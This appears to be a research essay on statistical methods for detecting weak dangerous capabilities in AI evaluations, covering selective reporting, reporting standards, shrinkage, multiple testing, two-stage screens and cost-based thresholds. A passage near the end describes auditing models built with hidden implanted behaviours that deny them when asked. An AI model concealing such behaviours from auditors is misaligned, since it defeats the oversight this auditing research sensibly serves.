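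A developer could also run two versions of a test and publish only the lower score. In the suite of forty, the one-sided 5% test detects a weak capability 64% of the time. If both versions are equally sensitive and their errors are independent, both detect the capability, and it reaches the report, 41% of the time. Publishing the lowest of three scores reduces this to 26%. Publishing the higher of two scores, much as Anthropic does with its snapshots, raises the chance of detection to 87% but nearly doubles the chance of a false alarm for each absent capability.

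Leaving out a single failure matters most when it is the only one. Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05% on 520 prompts. Finding no harmful outputs multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, and finding one multiplies them by 1.54. If a developer dismissed the one harmful output as a glitch and reported none, readers' odds would be half what they should be. The developer may have a good reason to exclude an output, such as a scoring error, but readers can assess that reason only if the report mentions the exclusion.

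Selective reporting has a long history in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues mention that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. In AI, they cite companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on certain general benchmarks, and they say such practices could become a problem for safety testing. Reporting can also be selective without bad faith. A team that looks harder for bugs in tests with worrying results than in tests with reassuring ones will discard more high scores than low ones.

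Some developers publish no results. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but did not share the scores.

### What reviews of model reports have found

For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually, two of the researchers scored each evaluation separately, then all three resolved disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for some evaluation, another eight were at least partly met, and no report met the remaining seven.

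Individual evaluations did worse than these totals suggest. In the Gemini report, no evaluation fully or partly met more than 5 of its 19 applicable criteria. The best evaluation in the Claude report met 11 of 23. In the o3 report, one test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20, and a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. The reports also omitted different information. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without intervals.

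None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without knowing what those results would be, readers will find a reassuring verdict hard to assess. OpenAI placed o3 below its High level of capability, although the model matched or beat human experts on three of the four reported biology tests, and did not say what score would have changed that rating. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. With 33 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Anthropic gave no scores for Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks and wrote only that it generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

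Reed and colleagues chose three reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so typical practice was probably worse. They scored the reports against a standard they had helped to write, and they accept that others might score some items differently. Three reports are too few to describe the industry, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

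In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on each other. The count covers only rates of harmful output, so it provides little evidence about how developers report capability scores. Kaur has left the full audit for a separate paper.

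Developers answered some of these criticisms in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives human baselines and names the work the company skipped, so readers can judge its reasons. OpenAI published its threshold and its adjustment for refusals for GPT-Rosalind-6. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included a variant without biological safeguards. None of these disclosures can show whether a developer ran other tests and did not report them.

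### Why developers withhold detail

Developers may leave out details that would help an attacker. A question about modifying a pathogen may reveal which step is hardest, and a full account of how evaluators bypassed the safeguards could serve as instructions. Developers also have to protect their tests, because a published question may end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer it from memory. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. Time is also short, because several teams may have to finish and review their evaluations just before a release. Reed and colleagues offer some of these reasons as guesses about why particular items were missing, and the developers may have had others.

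McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers can leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. For test questions, they suggest publishing one redacted example, which conveys the test's difficulty but reveals little of its content. OpenAI included such an example in its 2024 report on biological threats.

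An outside institute can confirm that the elicitation it reviewed was thorough, but it cannot vouch for tests that the developer never showed it. None of these reasons justifies omitting basic statistics. The number of questions, the number of runs and the standard error would not help someone build a weapon, and the developer already has them when it calculates the score.

### What reporting standards ask for

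STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, from the threat that a test represents to the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting it partly. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with advice from 23 outside experts. They limited the first version to chemical and biological benchmarks, so it does not fully cover uplift trials or red-teaming. STREAM rates only the quality of the reporting, so a poor evaluation can earn full marks if the developer describes it well.

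STREAM's criteria include reporting uncertainty measures, the number of runs and the number of test items, partly because the number of items shows whether a test was large enough. None of the criteria covers the smallest effect that a test could reliably detect. Readers can work this out from the standard error, because a one-sided 5% test has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.5 standard errors. If a score has a standard error of 5 points and is compared with a fixed value, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 12 points.

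STREAM addresses missed detections more directly. Under the standard, developers should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test. They should also describe the elicitation, the active safeguards, and what evidence would have reversed their conclusion. But a developer can meet these criteria with a rule that often misses capabilities. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60% on an easy test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. If that test had 48 questions, a model with a true success rate of 65% would score below 60% about one time in five.

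STREAM's largest gap is that it has no criterion for listing tests that the developer ran but left out of the report. Most of its criteria apply to each evaluation that appears in the report, so a developer could even improve its record by dropping a badly documented test. One of the sample texts mentions unreported internal testing of 12 threat scenarios and gives information hazards as the reason for not reporting it. Developers who want to disclose such tests can follow this example.

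Kaur proposes a template that is stricter about statistical power. For each type of harm, the developer would publish the number of harmful outputs, the number of independent trials, the smallest effect the test was designed to detect and the power to detect it. The developer would also report the result of a positive control, which measures missed detections directly. Kaur also recommends registering the harm categories and decision rules in advance, so that readers could compare the plan with the report and ask about anything missing. So far this is one researcher's proposal, and estimating some of the entries would take much more work.

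Government guidance is less specific about hazards. In January 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, released a draft called AI 800-2, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary, voluntary guidance on benchmark tests. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft tells evaluators to account for chance in both the model's answers and the choice of test items. It also recommends that they consider publishing results for individual items alongside averages. Item-level results would expose changes that an average hides, but they would reveal nothing about a benchmark that the developer left out. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and advises evaluators to qualify their claims. In July 2026 NIST published another draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).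 NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government institutes, covers automated evaluations but not the interpretation of results, which includes deciding whether a low score means that a capability is absent.

The European Union relies more on disclosure to a regulator. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may shape expectations worldwide. According to the law firm BCLP, developers that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing it on the market. The office can therefore receive results that are not published.

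The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, who might notice a missing test. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Code exempts developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator and models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, so a developer could qualify more easily with a small test. If the earlier model's true success rate is 50% and the new model's is 60%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 59% of the time when each model attempts 100 tasks.

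## Which methods recover weak effects?

Full disclosure lets outsiders notice a weak result, but it doesn't help anyone tell that result from noise. Statisticians have several remedies for the problems that shrinkage, selection and corrections for multiple tests cause for weak effects, but many only improve the estimates of effects that were already conspicuous. Detecting more weak effects usually requires combining evidence from several tests or collecting more data where it is most useful.

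### Limiting how far an estimate can move

In 1971, Efron and Morris pointed out that the usual Bayesian estimate has a high expected error when the true effect is far from the prior mean. They proposed a compromise between that estimate and the raw one, called limited translation, and extended it to the James–Stein formula a year later. For a raw estimate x with a standard error of 1, full shrinkage moves x towards the prior mean M by (1 − B) × |x − M|. Limited translation moves x by the same amount, up to a maximum of k.

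With this rule and a known prior, the expected squared error for a single effect is at most 1 + k², however unusual the effect. The cap of 0.68 standard errors in Efron and Morris's baseball study lowered the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the overall improvement from shrinkage. The estimate for Clemente rose from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. But the cap made the estimate for Munson worse, because his poor start was bad luck and his estimate needed the full correction. With the cap, a scout looking for players above .300 would have reported three names instead of none, and would have been right only about Clemente.

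The table applies the same cap to the suite of forty.

| | Raw | Fully shrunk | Capped at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 40 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Squared error for the strong capability | 1 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Chance that a weak estimate is above 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Average false alarms above 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the strong estimate is above 4 | 0.84 | under 0.01 | 0.63 |

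The cap barely increases total error and corrects most of the distortion in the strong capability's estimate. It helps the weak capabilities less, and only because the threshold stays at 1.5. Because all forty tests are equally precise, the cap does not change the ranking, so evaluators could get the same list by reporting every raw estimate above 2.18.

The cap is more useful when some tests have few trials. A test with a quarter of the usual data has a standard error of 2. Under full shrinkage, a weak capability had a 2% chance of passing the threshold of 1.5 on such a test, and the strong one had a 30% chance. A cap of 0.68 standard errors raises those chances to 33% and 86%, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm on each small test of an absent capability from about 0.1% to 8%.

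*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) describes the choice of k as a trade-off between accuracy for effects near zero and the largest possible error. A developer could choose k before the tests by deciding how much it is willing to underestimate any one hazard.

### Heavy-tailed priors

In *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, Koenker and Gu (2026) derive the capped rule, known as limited translation, from doubts about the prior. They suppose that most measurements fit the normal model but that some share could come from any distribution, and they plan for the least informative case. With a prior in which every effect is zero, the same reasoning gives the soft threshold of the lasso, which sets small estimates to zero. The approach therefore protects effects that are large by the standard of the original prior.

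An overconfident prior can fail badly. In one of Koenker and Gu's examples, the prior assumes that every effect is either −2 or 2. The Bayesian estimate can then never be above 2, so a true effect of 5 always produces a squared error of at least 9, and the error grows without limit as the true effect increases. Koenker and Gu modify the prior by moving up to a fifth of its probability to other values, which keeps the expected squared error to at most about 1.67 for any effect.

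A heavy-tailed prior has a similar purpose. It gives very large effects a small but realistic probability, so a very high estimate no longer looks like luck. A common choice is the Cauchy distribution. If evaluators centre it on zero and scale it so that half the effects lie within 0.5 of zero, a raw estimate of 5 becomes 4.5, whereas the normal model for the suite of forty lowers it to 2.7. But a raw estimate of 2 becomes 0.9, lower than the 1.2 from the normal model. The heavy-tailed prior therefore preserves strong effects better than the normal model but shrinks weak ones more, much as the horseshoe prior shrinks intermediate ones.

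Evaluators can also estimate the shape of the prior from the results. Koenker and Gu do this and then add a little probability in the tails as a safeguard. This approach is attractive when there are thousands of effects, but forty noisy estimates contain little information about the prior's shape.

### Undoing the bias of the lasso

The lasso sets small coefficients to zero and shrinks the others. The debiased lasso adds back an estimate of what the penalty removed. Cun-Hui Zhang and Stephanie Zhang developed the idea in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011), which appeared in a journal in 2014, the same year as related work by Sara van de Geer and colleagues. *De-biasing the Lasso* (2015) gives the general form:

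debiased estimate = lasso estimate + (1/n) × M × Xᵀ × (y − X × lasso estimate).

Here y contains the n scores, X records how much each task draws on each capability, and the expression in brackets is the part of the scores that the lasso left unexplained. The matrix M roughly undoes the overlap between capabilities. If the lasso set a real capability to zero, its contribution is still in the unexplained part, and the correction recovers it.

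For a suite of separate tests, the debiasing formula returns the raw estimates. If the universal threshold set an estimate of 1.9 to zero, the formula restores it to 1.9 with its original standard error, so evaluators could have skipped the lasso. Debiasing is useful when long exercises draw on several capabilities at once and there are more candidate capabilities than tasks, because ordinary least squares then has no unique answer. *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (2013) shows how to calculate an ordinary 95% interval for each debiased coefficient. These intervals do not depend on the minimum-signal condition, so they remain valid for weak effects.

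These methods depend on few effects being real. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026), a review and replication of this work, states that the number of real effects must be small compared with √n / log p, where n is the number of tasks and p is the number of candidate capabilities. With 100 tasks and 200 capabilities, that expression is 1.9. The condition describes what happens as samples grow, so 1.9 is only a rough guide, but six real capabilities would be well above it. Also, no formula can separate two capabilities that every task uses together.

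Debiasing prevents one kind of missed detection, where software sets the estimate of a real effect to zero and nobody re-examines it. It does not make the effect easier to tell from noise. Evaluators who then test 200 debiased coefficients have the same multiple-testing problem as before.

### Intervals for results chosen because they were high

An ordinary 95% interval is unreliable if evaluators calculate it only for high scores. In *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (2005), Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a correction that limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. If evaluators select R of m results, each interval gets a confidence level of 1 − R × α/m instead of 1 − α.

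About six of the forty capabilities in the suite are significant in the one-sided 5% test and so are reported. Each interval therefore has a confidence level of 1 − 6 × 0.05/40, or 99.25%, and extends 2.67 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. A weak capability with an estimate of 2.6 has an interval from about −0.1 to 5.3.

*General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals* (Zhao, 2022) argues that these intervals are always wider than they need to be. Selection by a threshold mostly inflates estimates, so the true effect is more likely to be far below the estimate than far above it. *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals* (Frostig and Benjamini, 2025) therefore keeps roughly the adjusted limit at the end nearer zero and uses the ordinary limit at the other end. For the estimate of 2.6, this gives an interval from about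 −0.1 to 4.6, whose centre, 2.2, is closer than the estimate to the true effect of 2.

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey addressed the related question of how good the top-scoring option really is in a 2024 article on "inference on winners". As *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains, they use the distribution of the winning estimate given that it won, a normal curve cut off at the point where it would have lost. The same calculation works for a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1.645, an estimate of 2.6 would be the median passing result if the true effect were 2.25. But for an estimate of 1.7, barely above the threshold, the true effect would have to be about −11. The calculation can't distinguish an ordinary narrow pass from an enormous stroke of luck, and its intervals can become extremely long.

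The conditional test can hide real capabilities. According to *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), it confirms the top result only if its p-value is less than α times the next smallest one. Suppose a model has two capabilities, each with a true effect of 5. At the 5% level, the test would fail to confirm the higher one nearly a third of the time because the other was also high. Andrews and his co-authors also offer a hybrid method, which sets outer limits on the conditional interval to keep it from becoming extremely wide. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid interval stays somewhat wider than an ordinary one even when the winner is obvious. That paper's own method can also produce usable intervals for near-winners, which would suit a system card better than an interval for the top score alone.

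None of these intervals recovers a capability that the evaluators failed to select. They help detection only indirectly, by improving the plan for the next test. A weak capability that passes the universal threshold has an average estimate of 3.3, and a follow-up planned for an effect of that size had a real power of only 44%. The conditional calculation lowers that estimate to about 2.4. A follow-up planned for the lower value would be larger and would have about 65% power against the true effect.

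### Testing whether anything is there

Evaluators can also check whether a group of tests contains any real effect, without identifying which one. The simplest pooled test adds up the estimates. If all m true effects are zero, the sum has a standard error of √m. Real effects add up in proportion to their number, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of tests, so many slight effects can produce a clear total.

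John Tukey suggested a different pooled test in class notes from 1976, which Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey turned the remark into a statistic, the higher criticism:

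HC = √m × (share of tests significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95).

He took a value of 2 or more as evidence that the tests as a whole include some real effect. In a suite of forty, this means at least five significant results. Chance alone produces five or more in slightly under 5% of screens.

The table compares these pooled tests with the Bonferroni correction in two situations. In the first, a model has 15 very weak capabilities, each with a true effect of 1. The second is the usual suite, with the strong capability set aside because every method finds it.

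| Real effects | Sum test | At least five significant at 5% | Bonferroni finds at least one real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of size 1, among 40 | 0.77 | 0.61 | about 0.28 |
| 5 of size 2, among 39 | 0.48 | 0.58 | about 0.57 |

The sum test is far better than Bonferroni when a model is slightly dangerous in many ways, but worse when the model has five moderately weak capabilities, because the 34 absent ones add only noise. Counting significant results works fairly well in both cases. Evaluators don't know which case applies, so they might run both the sum and the count and split the 5% significance level between them.

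Donoho and Jin generalised Tukey's higher criticism statistic by calculating it at every significance level up to some maximum and taking the highest value. They proved that, as the number of tests grows, it detects a mixture of real and zero effects whenever the best possible test could, without needing to know how many effects are real or how large they are. Suppose 63 of 10,000 effects are real and all have the same size. By their formulas, the higher criticism can detect that some effects are real if they are larger than about 0.96 standard errors, compared with about 1.41 for a test based on the single highest estimate. Evaluators could identify the individual effects only if they were about 3.2 standard errors from zero. For effects between 0.96 and 3.2 standard errors, evaluators can know that a model has some of these capabilities without knowing which.

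These limits are for very large numbers of tests, far more than forty. The theory suggests a critical value of about √(2 log log m) for m tests, which is 1.6 for forty. But the smallest p-value alone pushes the generalised statistic above 4 in about 5% of screens of a harmless model, so evaluators would have to find the right critical value by simulation.

The sum and Tukey's count also need tests with independent errors. If the errors in all forty tests had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps from a shared scoring script, the sum test would raise a false alarm in 23% of screens instead of 5%. Pooling can also dilute real effects. Adding forty tests for capabilities that the model lacks would reduce the sum test's power against the 15 very weak capabilities from 0.77 to 0.51. Pooling within a hazard area chosen beforehand, such as biology, limits this dilution and makes a positive result easier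 to act on, because it narrows down where to look.

### Easier limits for the gravest hazards

Bonferroni divides the permitted error equally among the tests, but the shares can be unequal. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, give each test a weight, divide its p-value by that weight, and then apply the usual false discovery rate procedure. The weights must average 1, and the evaluators must set them before seeing the p-values. In their model, the false discovery rate then stays at or below its target even if the evaluators choose the weights badly. The same weights work with Bonferroni, where the limit for each test becomes its weight times α/m.

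Suppose evaluators judge two of the forty capabilities to be the gravest and give each a weight of 10. The other 38 must then each have a weight of 0.53. For the two gravest, the p-value limit rises from 0.00125 to 0.0125, and the chance of detecting a weak capability rises from 0.15 to 0.40. For each of the others, that chance falls from 0.15 to 0.11. If evaluators instead treat eight capabilities as grave and give each a weight of 4, the chances of detection are 0.28 for those eight and 0.08 for the rest. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) shows that, in general, concentrating the weight on a few tests greatly increases their power and only slightly reduces the power of the others.

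Genovese and colleagues, however, originally used these weights to favor hypotheses that are more likely to be real effects, which they distinguish from weighting errors by their importance. In genetics, for example, earlier family studies can suggest which regions to weight more heavily in later studies. An AI evaluator could similarly give more weight to a test if the previous model came close to the test's threshold.

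Evaluators can legitimately weight capabilities by gravity, because the limit on false alarms holds whatever the reason for choosing the weights. But weighting finds more real effects only if those effects tend to get larger weights. If the gravest capabilities are also the rarest, which seems plausible, evaluators who weight by gravity will on average find fewer capabilities than they would with equal weights. They may still be right to do so if missing a grave capability is much more harmful than missing several others. That judgement about harm is also relevant to where they set the threshold.

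### Screening first and retesting

The methods so far all use evidence from a single round of tests. A two-stage design adds a second round. Evaluators first run the whole suite and flag every capability whose estimate exceeds a low threshold. They then retest only the flagged capabilities, with far more data, and report those that pass a strict test on the new results.

In the suite of forty, suppose the mark is 0.5. The estimate for an absent capability exceeds it 31% of the time, so about 10.5 of the 34 absent capabilities are flagged by chance. The estimate for a weak capability exceeds it 93% of the time, and the estimate for the strong one almost always does. The evaluators therefore flag about 16 capabilities. They retest each with four times the original data, which halves the standard error to 0.5, so a weak capability is now 4 standard errors from zero. The Bonferroni correction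 for 16 tests requires an estimate at least 2.73 standard errors above zero, which a weak capability reaches with probability Φ(4 − 2.73) = 0.90. Its chance of passing both stages is 0.93 × 0.90, or about 0.84.

The retests require as much testing as about 65 first-round tests, so the whole design requires 2.6 times as much testing as the original suite. The fair comparison is with a single round that divides the same amount of testing evenly among all forty capabilities.

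| Design | Cost relative to the original suite | Chance of detecting a weak capability |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, Bonferroni | 1 | 0.15 |
| One stage with more data, Bonferroni | 2.6 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, new data only, Bonferroni for 16 | 2.6 | 0.84 |
| Two stages, all data combined, Bonferroni for 40 | 2.6 | about 0.88 |

The third design corrects for only 16 tests, which is valid because the new data played no part in choosing them. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, warn that evaluators must account for the first stage. If evaluators flagged 16 capabilities and then applied the limit for 16 tests to the old data, the chance of at least one false alarm would double to about 10%. They can safely use the old data if they combine it with the new and correct for all 40 tests, as in the last row. Here that design does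 slightly better than the third because it also uses the first-round data.

Geneticists have used two-stage designs to search many markers at once. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) describes a design that tests 500,000 genetic markers in 30% of the people first and carries only about 1,850 markers into the second stage. It costs 40% as much as a one-stage study with similar power. For experiments with several treatments and a total sample of 10,000, *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) found that two-stage designs were better than a single stage for all but the smallest effects.

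The first-round threshold has to be low, because retesting can't recover capabilities that the first round misses. If the evaluators flagged only estimates above 1.645, they would miss 36% of the weak capabilities. DISCO, DeepMind's search procedure, takes a similar risk when it abandons unpromising hypotheses after one batch. Even with a low threshold, the two-stage design misses most very weak capabilities. For a true effect of 1, it raises the chance of detection from 0.08 to 0.16.

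Retesting also lets evaluators improve their elicitation, since they can build better scaffolding for 16 tests than for 40. But a test whose first elicitation failed completely has only a 31% chance of being flagged, even if the capability is strong. For grave hazards, retesting would be sensible regardless of the first score.

The main objection to retesting is that it takes time and effort just before a release, when teams have the least time. It suits automated question sets, which are easy to extend, much better than trials with human participants, where each new round takes weeks. A developer could at least publish a list of the flagged capabilities it has not yet retested and say that they are unresolved.

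### Calibration with a planted capability

The formulas behind all these power values assume that standard errors are known and elicitation is complete. Evaluators can check these assumptions by running their whole procedure on a model with a known weak capability and counting how often the report includes that capability.

Evaluators can easily create a weak effect of known size by mixing answers from two models. For one test in the suite, they take the answers to a random 10% of the tasks from a model that solves nearly every task, and the rest from a model that solves almost none. The true success rate is then about 10%, and the evaluators don't tell the analysts who write the report which test they altered. This checks the shrinkage, thresholds and corrections, but not elicitation. To check elicitation too, the evaluators would have to train a model until it had a slight ability, then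 measure that ability with many more trials than the screen uses.

Measuring a detection rate takes a fair number of planted cases. If a screen finds 13 of 20, the estimated rate is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 82%. Twenty cases are enough to distinguish the uncorrected 5% test from Bonferroni, but narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take almost 90. Even finding all 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. The evaluators should also include unaltered models, because otherwise a screen that reported everything would score perfectly.

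AuditBench, a collection of 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 14 implanted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties and excessive deference to the user. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked, and some show them subtly while others show them overtly. The most effective auditing tools used other AI models to generate varied prompts. However, the implanted behaviours are tendencies, such as opposing AI regulation, and not hazardous skills of a measured size.

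In its later study, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* measured the size of planted behaviours before testing its method, then kept only the seven models in which they were strong. The six rejected models might have been more useful for calibrating missed detections. Anthropic's saboteurs were also overt, and DeepMind planted its rare behaviours in a simulation without language models. None of these studies planted a weak dangerous capability and counted how often a full evaluation suite reported it.

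A detection rate measured on planted cases may also overstate the rate for real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that behaviours were easier to uncover in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and that better training against confession made them even harder to find. The chance of finding a capability therefore depends on how the model acquired it, and planted capabilities are acquired differently from those that arise in ordinary training. The detection rate may depend on severity too. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, notes that evaluators expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve and plan to test for them differently. A screen that finds 80% of planted weaknesses in multiple-choice chemistry could have a much lower rate for a long laboratory protocol,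 so evaluators would need planted cases for each kind of test they rely on.

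## Where should the reporting threshold be set?

Even with better methods and more data, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a capability. The usual 5% level is a convention that doesn't account for the harm caused by false alarms and missed detections. A short calculation gives a threshold that does.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let C be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability, given the test result, that the capability is real. If the evaluators report the capability, their expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If they leave it out, their expected loss is p × M. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

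(1 − p) × C < p × M, which means p > C / (C + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, evaluators should report any capability that is more likely real than not. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, they should report any capability with more than a 5% chance of being real.

In the suite of forty, p comes from Bayes' rule. The strong capability can be left aside, because almost any rule finds it. Of the other 39 capabilities, five are weak and 34 are absent, so the odds that any one of them is real are 5 to 34 before testing. An estimate of x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely if the true effect is 2 as if it is zero. Multiplying the odds by that factor and setting the result equal to C/M gives the threshold:

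x = 1 + ½ × ln(6.8 × C/M).

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Report if p is above | Estimate needed | Chance of detecting a weak capability | Average false alarms | Average misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.96 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.15 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.94 | about 11 | 0.3 |

The formula also shows when the conventional rules are the best choice. The one-sided 5% test, with its threshold of 1.645, is best here if a miss is about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Bonferroni's threshold of 3.02 is best only if a false alarm is about eight times as bad as a miss.

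Before any test, each of the 39 capabilities has a 13% chance of being real. If a miss is more than 6.8 times as harmful as a false alarm, that chance alone justifies a report, and testing serves to rule capabilities out. An ordinary significance test does this badly. When a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, testing at the 5% level has an expected harm equal to 36 false alarms. Reporting all 39 capabilities without testing would reduce this to 34, and using the threshold of 0.49 reduces it to 17.

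Unlike Bonferroni, this rule does not become stricter as the suite grows. If the evaluators ran 400 tests and the same share of capabilities were real, the threshold would still be 1.96 when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, whereas Bonferroni's would rise to 3.66. But the evaluators have to estimate that share, which nobody knows for a new model. Overestimating the odds that a capability is real by a factor of two lowers the threshold as much as overestimating the harm of a miss by a factor of two.

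### Who bears the costs?

A false alarm mainly harms the developer and its customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

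Safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse. This could slow or stop a long-running task unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops. If the model lacked the capability, these interruptions would needlessly affect both these users and people who wanted the model's help finding flaws in their own systems.

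A miss mostly harms people outside the company, which gives a developer a reason to set its threshold too high. Suppose a miss does society 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer expects to bear only about a quarter of the harm from a miss and all of the harm from a false alarm. For the developer, a miss is then only about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. If it sets its threshold using that ratio, it will choose 1.15 instead of 0.49, and the average number of missed capabilities will rise from 0.3 to 1.0.

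The harm from a miss or a false alarm is also very uncertain. The rule can use average harms as long as this uncertainty is unrelated to whether the capability is real. But a rare catastrophe can dominate the average. If 99 misses in 100 do as much harm as a false alarm and the remaining one does about 1,800 times as much, the average miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold then depends almost entirely on the chance and size of the catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well.

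In this suite, underestimating how bad a miss is does more harm than overestimating it. If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm but the evaluators use the threshold for 19, the added harm equals that of about three false alarms. If a miss is 19 times as bad and they use the threshold for 5, the added harm equals that of about six.

The calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but people who receive constant alarms may stop responding to them. About 30% of the capabilities reported at a threshold of 0.49 are real, compared with 75% at 1.96. Readers who followed up fewer than 55% of the entries in the 0.49 report, chosen without regard to their strength, would act on fewer real capabilities than readers who followed up every entry in the 1.96 report. No study appears to have measured how people respond to repeated false alarms from AI evaluations, so the size of this effect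 is uncertain.

Developers can reduce the problem by setting a different threshold for each action. A needless retest does little harm, so a low probability is enough to justify one, as in a two-stage screen. Delaying a release calls for a higher probability because a needless delay does more harm. The report can then list a capability as unresolved without triggering every safeguard at once.

### Estimate, bound or probability?

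Luettgau and colleagues advise evaluators to account for uncertainty when a result lies near a threshold, but evaluators still have to choose which end of the uncertainty interval to compare with the threshold. The table shows how much this choice matters if the level of concern is an effect of 1.5. Each cell gives the chance of reporting a weak capability, then the chance of reporting an absent one. The bounds are one-sided 95% limits, 1.645 standard errors from the estimate.

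| Report if this is above 1.5 | A quarter of the usual data | Usual data | Four times the usual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.60 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.07 | 0.84 / 0.001 |
| Upper bound | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.996 / 0.09 |
| Lower bound | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.001 | 0.26 / under 0.001 |

A threshold on the estimate ignores how much data the estimate is based on. A threshold on the lower bound gives a developer a reason to test less, because less data widens the interval, which keeps the lower bound below the threshold and the capability out of the report. A threshold on the upper bound gives the developer a reason to test more, but it is equivalent to the reversed null hypothesis, and with the usual amount of data the developer would report more than half of the capabilities that the model lacks.

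Evaluators could instead report a capability when the probability that its effect is above 1.5 exceeds C/(C + M). In the suite of forty, only real capabilities have effects that large, so this is the same as the cost-based rule. On small tests, its results depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false report. With a quarter of the usual data, if the two are equally bad, an estimate has to reach 4.8 to be reported, and the rule detects 8% of weak capabilities, about as many as the lower-bound rule. If a miss is 19 times as bad, evaluators report any estimate above −1.1. The rule then detects 94% of weak capabilities but also reports 70% of absent ones, much like the upper-bound rule.

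Whether to use the lower or upper end of an interval depends partly on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. With a very broad prior, requiring the lower 95% bound to be above the level of concern amounts to requiring a 95% probability that the true value is above it, which makes sense if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Using the upper bound requires only a 5% probability, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The probability rule makes this judgement explicit, but it depends on a prior, and a developer that wants to avoid reporting a capability could choose a sceptical one. Publishing the probability under several priors would make such a choice easier to notice.

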